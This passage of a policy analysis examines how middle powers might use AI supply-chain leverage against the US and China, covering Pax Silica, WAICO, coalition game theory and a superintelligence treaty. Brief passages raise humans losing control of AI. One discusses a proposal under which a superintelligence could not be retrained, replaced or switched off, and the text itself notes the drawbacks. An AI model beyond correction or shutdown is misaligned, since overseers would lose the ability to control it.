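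In August, Reuters saw a draft State Department letter that would make Pax Silica membership exclusive. The letter is addressed to the 35 countries that signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser declaration from the June summit, and says they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington meant to send it.

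The United States' immediate concern was a new Chinese organisation, but the draft does not mention China. Brookings notes that the wording could also rule out a group of middle powers with no Chinese involvement. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands might then breach their commitment to the United States by pooling with each other.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026, with 29 founding members. Its main attraction is China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* contrasts this with Pax Silica's offer of investment and shared controls. China may come to offer less, because it is considering limits on foreign access to its best models.

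Kazakhstan signed up to both the American-led Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO within weeks. It has large reserves of critical minerals and is the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* attributes the choice to the country's need for technology from both powers and its wish for a say in the rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should be only a consumer of AI.

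Washington has since signalled that Kazakhstan may have to choose between the United States and China (RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*). In November, however, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described the country as working with both. A mineral exporter courted by both powers can probably hedge more easily than a company like ASML, whose products need American parts.

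In August, Reuters knew of no other country that belonged to both groups, so none of the main suppliers in Pax Silica was known to belong to WAICO. China's group has many possible customers for AI, but China is the only member that holds major chokepoints.

### What the groups do about AI safety

Pax Silica does almost nothing about AI safety. Its founding declaration mentions "trustworthy systems" once. The San Francisco Declaration proposes working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security, but none on dangerous models. Signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026)). Britain belongs to Pax Silica but is taking its own safety proposal, the Manchester Compact, to the G20.

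WAICO is more closely connected to AI safety. When China first proposed the organisation in July 2025, it also published a global governance plan that called for risk testing and for countries to share information about threats. But the plan is not binding, and spreading open-weight models makes some limits harder to enforce because nobody can recall the copies.

The United States and China discuss AI safety outside Pax Silica and WAICO, in the dialogue that Trump and Xi set up in September, so joining either group gives a middle power no seat in those talks. Even in that dialogue, AI ranks below nuclear weapons. On 19 November, Xi, Putin and Trump issued a joint declaration that promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)).

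### Access to models as a chokepoint

Middle powers also depend on the two leaders for AI models. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls.

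The directive took effect much faster than a halt in hardware supply would, since even a halt to finished chips took two months to have an effect in the earlier example. A company can immediately withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, cutting off every business that has built a product on it.

Substitutes weaken this chokepoint. Späth (2026) observes in *The Great AI Game* that open models have consistently come close to frontier performance within months. A country that lost access to American models could switch to one of these and lose several months of progress. This would be tolerable for most office work but more serious for a bank or power company that relied on the best model to find security flaws before attackers did.

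Using the chokepoint also encourages customers to leave. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects calls for AI sovereignty to push much of the world towards Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). The June suspension also hurt Washington, because Americans lost access to the models. If companies could verify nationality, a second directive could spare American users.

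For a supplier state, the directive increases R(t), the harm from retaliation. If South Korea threatened to withhold memory from American companies, it would risk losing access to their models the same day, well before the memory shortage slowed any American data centre.

### Modular sovereignty

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea reduce this exposure through "modular sovereignty". They would keep control of the most important layers of AI, such as data, industrial uses and the ability to move between cloud providers, and accept dependence in the others. They would share whatever needs scale, including large training runs, computing power and testing, while each country controlled its own applications.

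The proposal focuses on AI for machines and industry. Competing with China on price would not work there, since China accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. Brookings therefore singles out hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers may refuse a foreign-controlled system however cheap it is. A first project could build on Japan's Noetra, which already has 44 companies and organisations as investors.

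Part of the money would come from existing government purchasing. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. Committing 1 percent of that to the group's products would provide €20 billion a year, twice the total public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" (very large data centres). Companies could borrow against these orders.

Brookings is fairly open about the obstacles:

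| Obstacle | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| The plan needs several hundred billion dollars, and likely public sources offer tens of billions | A European bond, national funds, private investors and guaranteed orders |
| The EU's long-term budget needs the consent of every member state | Redirect existing purchasing |
| Trade rules restrict discrimination against foreign suppliers | Use the exceptions for national security |
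| Washington could retaliate through chip licences, cloud contracts, tariffs or security ties | Stockpile chips, use several suppliers and make software easy to move |
| EU members compete with each other, and Japan and South Korea distrust each other over technology | Begin with a small group and let others join |

The answer to American retaliation looks the weakest. Nearly all the shared computing, including Noetra's cluster, would run on American processors. A stockpile of chips loses much of its value within a few years, though it would still provide some useful time in a dispute.

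Brookings also advises against using lithography machines or memory to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. Modular sovereignty would therefore not by itself push Washington or Beijing towards limits on AI. It would make retaliation easier to survive, which is the condition on which the Netherlands and South Korea are weakest.

### Why a pool of suppliers breaks up

Suppose the Netherlands and South Korea agree to withhold supplies until Washington meets a shared demand. Washington privately offers each a deal, with generous terms if the other holds out. If both settle, Washington is no longer under pressure and each gets much less. If one holds out alone, it faces all the retaliation. The numbers in this table are invented, and each cell lists the Dutch result first.

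| | South Korea holds | South Korea settles |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands holds** | 6, 6 | −4, 8 |
| **Netherlands settles** | 8, −4 | 2, 2 |

The Dutch do better by settling, whatever South Korea does. They get 8 instead of 6 if South Korea holds, and 2 instead of −4 if South Korea settles. South Korea is in the same position, so both settle and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 6 if both had held.

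The United States already negotiates over the AI supply chain with one country at a time. The Dutch exemption of 2024, the licences for Korean plants in China, Taiwan's tariff deal and the UAE's chip approvals all came from separate talks.

A promise to stay together does not change the numbers, but a deposit can. Suppose each supplier puts something worth d into the pool beforehand. A supplier that settles alone forfeits its deposit to the other, and if both settle, each takes its own back. Holding is then the better choice for a supplier that thinks its partner will hold with probability p when

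p > (6 − d) / 4.

With no deposit, holding is a supplier's better choice only if p, the probability that the other supplier holds, is above 1.5, which is impossible. With a deposit of 4, p has to be above 0.5. With a deposit above 6, holding is the better choice whatever the other supplier does.

Governments are unlikely to put up cash as a guarantee that they will stay in an alliance, but shared assets could serve the same purpose. Brookings proposes that members get access to common computing power, intellectual property and public contracts only while they keep contributing. A country that left would lose that access, and the remaining members could use its share to absorb the effects of retaliation.

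Repeated dealings also help. If the same choice came up every year, and one betrayal ended cooperation for good, the pool could hold even without deposits, as long as each government valued next year's result at least a third as much as this year's. But a government facing an election may not expect to be in office for the next round.

Washington can also raise its offer. With deposits of 4, settling becomes the better choice again, whatever the other supplier does, once the private deal is worth more than 10. The United States can make many such offers because it controls things that suppliers badly need, including processors, models and military protection. The exclusivity rule in the draft letter would weaken a pool further by penalizing membership itself.

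A group of middle powers that pools its supply chain leverage is most likely to last if it asks for something the United States already partly wants. The United States would then resist less and offer individual members smaller side deals to leave. Access to chip records for a safety agreement might be such a request, but an end to American export controls would not.

### Three shifts to the end of 2029

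These likelihoods are rough judgements. In the remaining 50 percent of cases, Pax Silica and WAICO remain loose groupings, and some countries keep ties to both.

| Shift | Likelihood | Motive | Checking | Enforcement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One US bloc with common export controls | 25% | Mixed | Slight help | Help, if Washington agrees | Help |
| Two rival blocs with exclusive membership | 20% | Harm | Harm | Harm | Mixed |
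| An independent group of suppliers | 5% | Slight help | Help | Mixed | Slight help |

**One US bloc** would form if the main suppliers adopted a common control list, perhaps because the MATCH Act left them little choice. No member could then undercut another by selling to a buyer that broke an agreement, and Washington could offer China relief from the controls on behalf of them all. Members could also apply the limits to data centres on their own territory, including in the Gulf. But Beijing would see the bloc as a way to contain China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by a state newspaper, already calls Pax Silica's signatories an exclusive small circle. Beijing would accept the bloc's chip records only if Chinese or neutral inspectors checked them.

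**Two rival blocs** would probably form if Washington sent a letter like the August draft and Beijing answered with exclusive terms for its own chips and models. Each side would trade less with the other and so have less to withhold. Brokers such as Singapore would be much less useful. Blocs could still help an agreement cover more countries, because each leader could bring in its own members. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s while leading opposed alliances. That required a shared fear of nuclear weapons spreading to other countries, and Washington and Beijing do not yet show a comparable fear of AI.

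**An independent group of suppliers** would need at least three of the main holders to set common terms for both the United States and China. China would have more reason to trust the group's chip records than those of a US bloc, and both powers could accept its inspectors more easily. The group's threats and rewards would still be weak, because US law applies to most of the machines, chips and memory involved. Its members would also have to want a safety agreement, and so far arguments for such a group have mostly been about industry and independence.

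## Proposals for middle powers to restrain the United States and China

One plan for an independent group of middle powers puts AI safety first. In late 2025, Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI safety, proposed that middle powers use a treaty to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence.

### A treaty that starts without the leaders

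A companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), sets out the reasoning. Once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead keeps growing. The race then ends with one country dominating the world, with humans losing control of the AI, or with a lagging country attacking the leader.

A middle power could ally itself with one of the leaders, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". For the strategy to succeed, that leader would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and then respect the middle power's sovereignty. If the first condition had a 50 percent chance of being met and each of the others 80 percent, the strategy would succeed about a quarter of the time.

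The proposed treaty would borrow its inspections and limits from a framework such as Scher and colleagues' draft. It adds a way to press other governments into joining even if neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to start. Members would:

- stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders, and restrict imports of their AI services
- punish forbidden research in agreed steps, from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation
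- treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack, and claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases
- take each step together, so that any retaliation falls on all of them

The claim of self-defence is legally weak. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises the right to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend it to attacks that are about to happen, but training a model is hard to classify as either an armed attack or an imminent one. Few of the likely members could threaten a nuclear power, and the companion paper calls deterrence by nuclear-armed middle powers "exceedingly shaky".

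### Who would have to sign

The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. The drafters chose this level so that early members would not bear the burdens of the treaty before the group had any influence.

The International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2025 that the world economy was worth about $117 trillion that year at market exchange rates. The United Nations put the world's population at 8.23 billion. The thresholds are therefore about $23.4 trillion and 1.65 billion people. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the UAE have a combined GDP of $8.9 trillion and 228 million people.

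| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The five suppliers | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| The five and the rest of the EU | 24.5% | 8.0% |
| The same, with Britain, Canada and Australia | 31.4% | 9.7% |
| The same, with Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Mexico | 36.4% | 20.2% |
| The five, the rest of the EU and India | 28.0% | 25.8% |
| The EU and India alone | 21.5% | 23.2% |

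Adding the rest of the EU to the five suppliers is enough to reach the GDP threshold, but the population threshold is much harder to reach. India has almost 18 percent of the world's people, so the treaty needs either India or several other large developing countries. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2026 it joined the American-led Pax Silica. Nigeria and countries like it have had very little part in designing any of these plans.

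The thresholds also do not measure control of the chip supply chain. The EU and India could bring the treaty into force without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. They could then withhold ASML's machines and German optics, but not advanced chips or high-bandwidth memory.

### Whether the penalties would be enough

Let A be what a government gains if both sides keep the limits, and D what it gains by racing while its rival holds back. Even a government that is certain its rival will comply keeps the limits only if the penalty for breaking them exceeds D − A. The drafters accept that leaders who believed superintelligence was close would put up with enormous losses for a chance at it.

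They therefore want governments to sign early, while ordinary economic pressure might still work. But governments have the least reason to accept such costs when the danger still looks remote. Experts discussed this problem at a workshop in June 2026. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a summary of the workshop from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that catastrophic risks have not been central to debates in middle powers, where governments worry more about dependence on foreign companies.

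The coalition could also break up if Washington offered each member a private deal, as described in the previous section. The drafters concede that their first version did not address this, and suggest heavy penalties for members that leave. They also need a country to go first. Alfour, one of the drafters, thinks a single G20 country could once have led the way, but calls this "quite unconceivable" now.

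ControlAI's chief executive has since made a different appeal. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) asks the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement, with export controls and sanctions against outsiders who try to develop it. Starting with the United States seems more promising because it controls the chip designs and many of the parts that the suppliers depend on. MIRI, which produced Scher and colleagues' draft, argues that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption if its members control advanced chips, factories and cloud access. A group without the United States would not control all three.

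### Access first, restraint later

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, expects American companies to build superintelligence and fears that other democracies will be left far behind. He wants these democracies to use Washington's need for allies against China as leverage. They would help the United States win and in return get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

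Davidson suggests several ways for middle powers to ensure that the United States would lose something by cutting off their access to AI. They could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, use AI throughout their economies, buy large stakes in the leading AI companies and support American foreign policy. Much later, they might ask for a way to disable American data centres if the United States broke the agreement.

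Access alone might be enough if most of the gains from AI go to the owners of the factories, skills and brands that use it. Let c be the share of the gains that AI companies keep, and w the share of those other assets that are outside the United States. If the AI companies are all American, other countries get

(1 − c) × w.

If AI companies keep 20 percent of the gains and other countries get 70 percent of the rest, those countries get 56 percent of the total. If the companies keep 80 percent, that share falls to 14 percent. The plan therefore depends on AI companies competing hard on price.

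Davidson proposes that middle powers turn to China if Washington refuses them access, and ultimately threaten to sell China the chips and chipmaking equipment that now go to the United States. He admits that governments would not consider this today. The countries with the scarcest products would also find the threat hardest to carry out. ASML's machines need light sources from San Diego, Japan and South Korea rely on American troops, and Taiwan would be supplying the government that claims its territory. Tran observes that even staying between the two powers is getting harder, because both try to limit what smaller states can do.

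If the United States pulled far ahead anyway, middle powers would ask it to slow down. Davidson thinks Washington might refuse, and that a pause would only postpone the problem. Middle powers would therefore also ask for a binding assurance that superintelligence will refuse to help the United States crush other countries.

The case for this assurance is that Washington would give up only an option it probably doesn't want. But for the assurance to be binding, the United States would have to be permanently unable to retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which would mean handing it political and military power. Inspectors couldn't confirm that the United States had lost this control by examining how a company trained the model, and Davidson compares the task to working out who would win a civil war. He recommends starting early with smaller requests, such as seeing the rules that powerful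 AI in the US government has to follow.

Davidson, who lives in Britain and says this makes him biased, also lists the downsides of his plan:

- A world with more strong countries could be more likely to go to war.
- Competition could drive countries to race towards dangerous technology, or to hand power to AI that doesn't share human goals.
- It would be harder to prevent harm from technologies that favour attackers, such as biological weapons.
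- Alerting middle powers to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner.

He counts possible pressure on the United States and China to slow down among the plan's benefits. But the plan has a further drawback for an agreement between the two countries. Middle powers would have influence because Washington needed them against Beijing, so an agreement that eased the rivalry would reduce that influence. Governments that followed the plan might therefore have mixed feelings about such an agreement.

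Some countries are already trying the first stage. Chatham House thinks the UAE won "substantial concessions" by aligning with Washington. But Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that the UAE could not ask for much, because persuading Washington to export the chips at all was already difficult.

Britain's technology deal with the United States ran into trouble when American negotiators brought in food safety standards, and OpenAI backed away from a planned British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht would rather middle powers made deals with AI companies, which would then have a reason to lobby Washington to let them keep their promises. He thinks a country that can offer a gigawatt of data centres within one to two years could get the same access as the American market.

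### The case against outside pressure

In his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that campaigners should stop trying to influence American AI development through other countries. His example is the EU's AI Act. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing it, and Leicht expects that if a rule became a real burden on American AI companies, they would get the US administration to intervene. He argues that foreign technology rules worked best when few senior politicians were paying attention, as with the EU's data protection law, and that AI now gets far too much attention for that.

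Leicht also thinks these efforts discredit safety advocates, because American opponents can dismiss AI safety as a European import and governments elsewhere distrust people who ask them to spend their limited influence on a global cause. Some campaigners have been reluctant to support data centres in Europe because the data centres might add another competitor to the AI race.

He praises the treaty proposal for being honest about what it would take to stop superintelligence from outside. But he calls it an all-in strategy "with no off-ramps", in which any member could gain a great deal by leaving.

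Leicht concedes that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage". He says using it would be "economically suicidal", but thinks they might do so if the next few years go badly enough for them. His earlier essay, *The Awareness Gap*, describes Dutch export controls on ASML as "an appealing desperation move". He treats a supply cut-off as a danger to avoid. He advises governments to defend people against the misuse of AI, protect their incomes, and trade control of scarce inputs in return for chips, models and military protection. He wants them to do this early, because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important.

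Some of the replies are about whether governments could hold a coalition together. In *The Moonshot* (June 2026), Leicht estimated that building a frontier AI laboratory outside the United States and China would cost about $500 billion over four years, and he doubted that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join. guywj replied that governments had never seriously tried to pool their existing leverage, which would cost much less. Both plans would fail if Washington drew the members away one by one, so guywj would test the cheaper one first. But guywj wants the coalition to win access to frontier AI, which would not limit what anyone builds.

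Supporters of the treaty reply to Leicht that avoiding extinction is in every country's national interest, and that a government that expected superintelligence to end its independence would be hard to buy off. Leicht's response is that nobody has got very far in persuading governments of this. The reaction to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable model in June supports him. According to the Stanford summary, other governments worried less about the model's dangers than about Washington's ability to switch it off. Their priorities could change if widely available models began to cause serious harm across borders.

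Leicht's argument about reputations has weakened since January. In November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on AI development, so it is harder to describe the idea as foreign. His argument that outside pressure fails has held up better, because those calls came from inside the United States and the US government has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

His objections also apply much less to countries that help with an agreement Washington already wants. A government that counted chips for both sides would not be dictating American policy, and it could ask to be paid for the work.

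### What earlier supplier coalitions achieved

Countries have often tried to withhold vital goods from a rival. The results have been mixed:

| Coalition | What it withheld | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile, 1941 | Oil, from Japan | Japan went to war with all three within five months |
| United States and Britain, 1944–49 | High-grade uranium ore, which they bought up | The Soviet Union used poorer ore and tested a bomb in 1949 |
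| CoCom, a group of American allies, 1949–94 | Advanced technology, from the Soviet bloc | Soviet computing stayed well behind, despite smuggling and illegal sales |
| Arab oil producers, 1973–74 | Oil, from the United States, the Netherlands and a few others | Some diplomatic gains, then years of effort to replace their oil |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | Nuclear equipment and materials, from states without safeguards | Slower proliferation, though India, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons |

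The 1973 oil embargo is the closest parallel to a threat by smaller suppliers against a superpower. The producers wanted Israel to leave the territories it had occupied in 1967. They cut output, and oil prices roughly quadrupled within months. Oil companies rerouted their tankers, so the embargoed countries were hardly worse off than other importers. Japan and the European Community issued statements more favourable to the Arab side, and Washington put more effort into peace talks.

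Israel pulled back some troops but kept most of the land, and the producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974. The importing countries founded the International Energy Agency, built up reserves and developed oil fields in Alaska and the North Sea. The share of world oil from OPEC, the main producers' group, fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third in 1985.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has lasted much longer. Seven countries founded it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. It now has 48 members. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. Military alliances and the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did more to limit the spread than the group's export rules.

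India continued its programme without the group's supplies and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The group exempted it from the ban in 2008. India, the country that could most easily bring the superintelligence treaty into force, therefore knows from experience that a state can outlast a supplier cartel's ban.

The proposed treaty would have weaker countries restrict sales to the two strongest, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States and the Soviet Union helped found, restricted sales to countries weaker than those two. Research on sanctions is also discouraging. The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions at least partly succeeded in about a third of cases since the First World War, and in about half of those with modest aims. The political scientist Robert Pape rechecked an earlier version of their list and accepted only five of its 40 successes. In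 most of these cases, a large economy was putting pressure on a much smaller one.

MIRI's *The Coalition* instead takes wartime alliances between rivals that faced a common threat as its precedent. That precedent fits a treaty led by the United States and China better than one against them, but the comparison holds only if both governments see AI as a common threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI with the American plans of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and finds some of the same obstacles. The Soviet Union rejected those plans, and both countries continued their nuclear weapons programs.

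### Delay, then replacement

The likelihoods below are rough judgements for the period to the end of 2029.

| Development | Likelihood | Motive | Checking | Enforcement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty against superintelligence takes effect without the United States or China | 1% | Mixed | Help | Mixed | Help |
| A main supplier gets guaranteed access to frontier AI in return for data centres or supplies | 40% | Little change | Little change | Slight harm | Little change |
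| A main supplier cuts off, or formally threatens to cut off, American AI companies | 3% | Harm | Harm | Harm | Little change |

Access deals would slightly weaken enforcement, because a supplier that had promised steady deliveries would find it harder to stop them if a buyer broke an agreement.

A cut-off would slow American AI for a while. In the earlier example, a country that received no new chips for two years had 110 units of compute instead of 224, or about half. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the loss sets a developer back by

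log(224 / 110) / log(3) ≈ 0.65 years,

or about eight months. If the country's compute would otherwise have doubled every year, the delay would be about 15 months. Both figures are probably too low, because developers also need chips to discover better methods.

A halt would mainly slow American developers, because Chinese developers already get few chips from TSMC. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than about 6 to 12 months, so a two-year halt could erase most or all of it. Washington would see the suppliers as helping China, whatever they said about safety.

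The United States could also retaliate first. In June, Washington gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice to restrict its models, according to the Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026).

The United States and China would then try to replace what they had lost. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that they would build domestic supply chains "in a handful of years". The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that no amount of money can quickly reproduce decades of accumulated learning.

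How quickly the United States or China could replace middle powers' supplies depends on the input. The United States already has advanced factories on its soil and could probably expand its chip and memory production within several years. Producing EUV machines would take much longer. China has invested more than $250 billion in chipmaking since 2019, according to Bain's *Technology Report*, but is still unlikely to produce EUV machines in volume before the early 2030s.

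The Stanford summary warns that suppliers may be able to use this kind of leverage only once. A cut-off would therefore help a safety agreement only if the United States and China used the delay to negotiate one. China would have little reason to hurry while the United States was short of chips.
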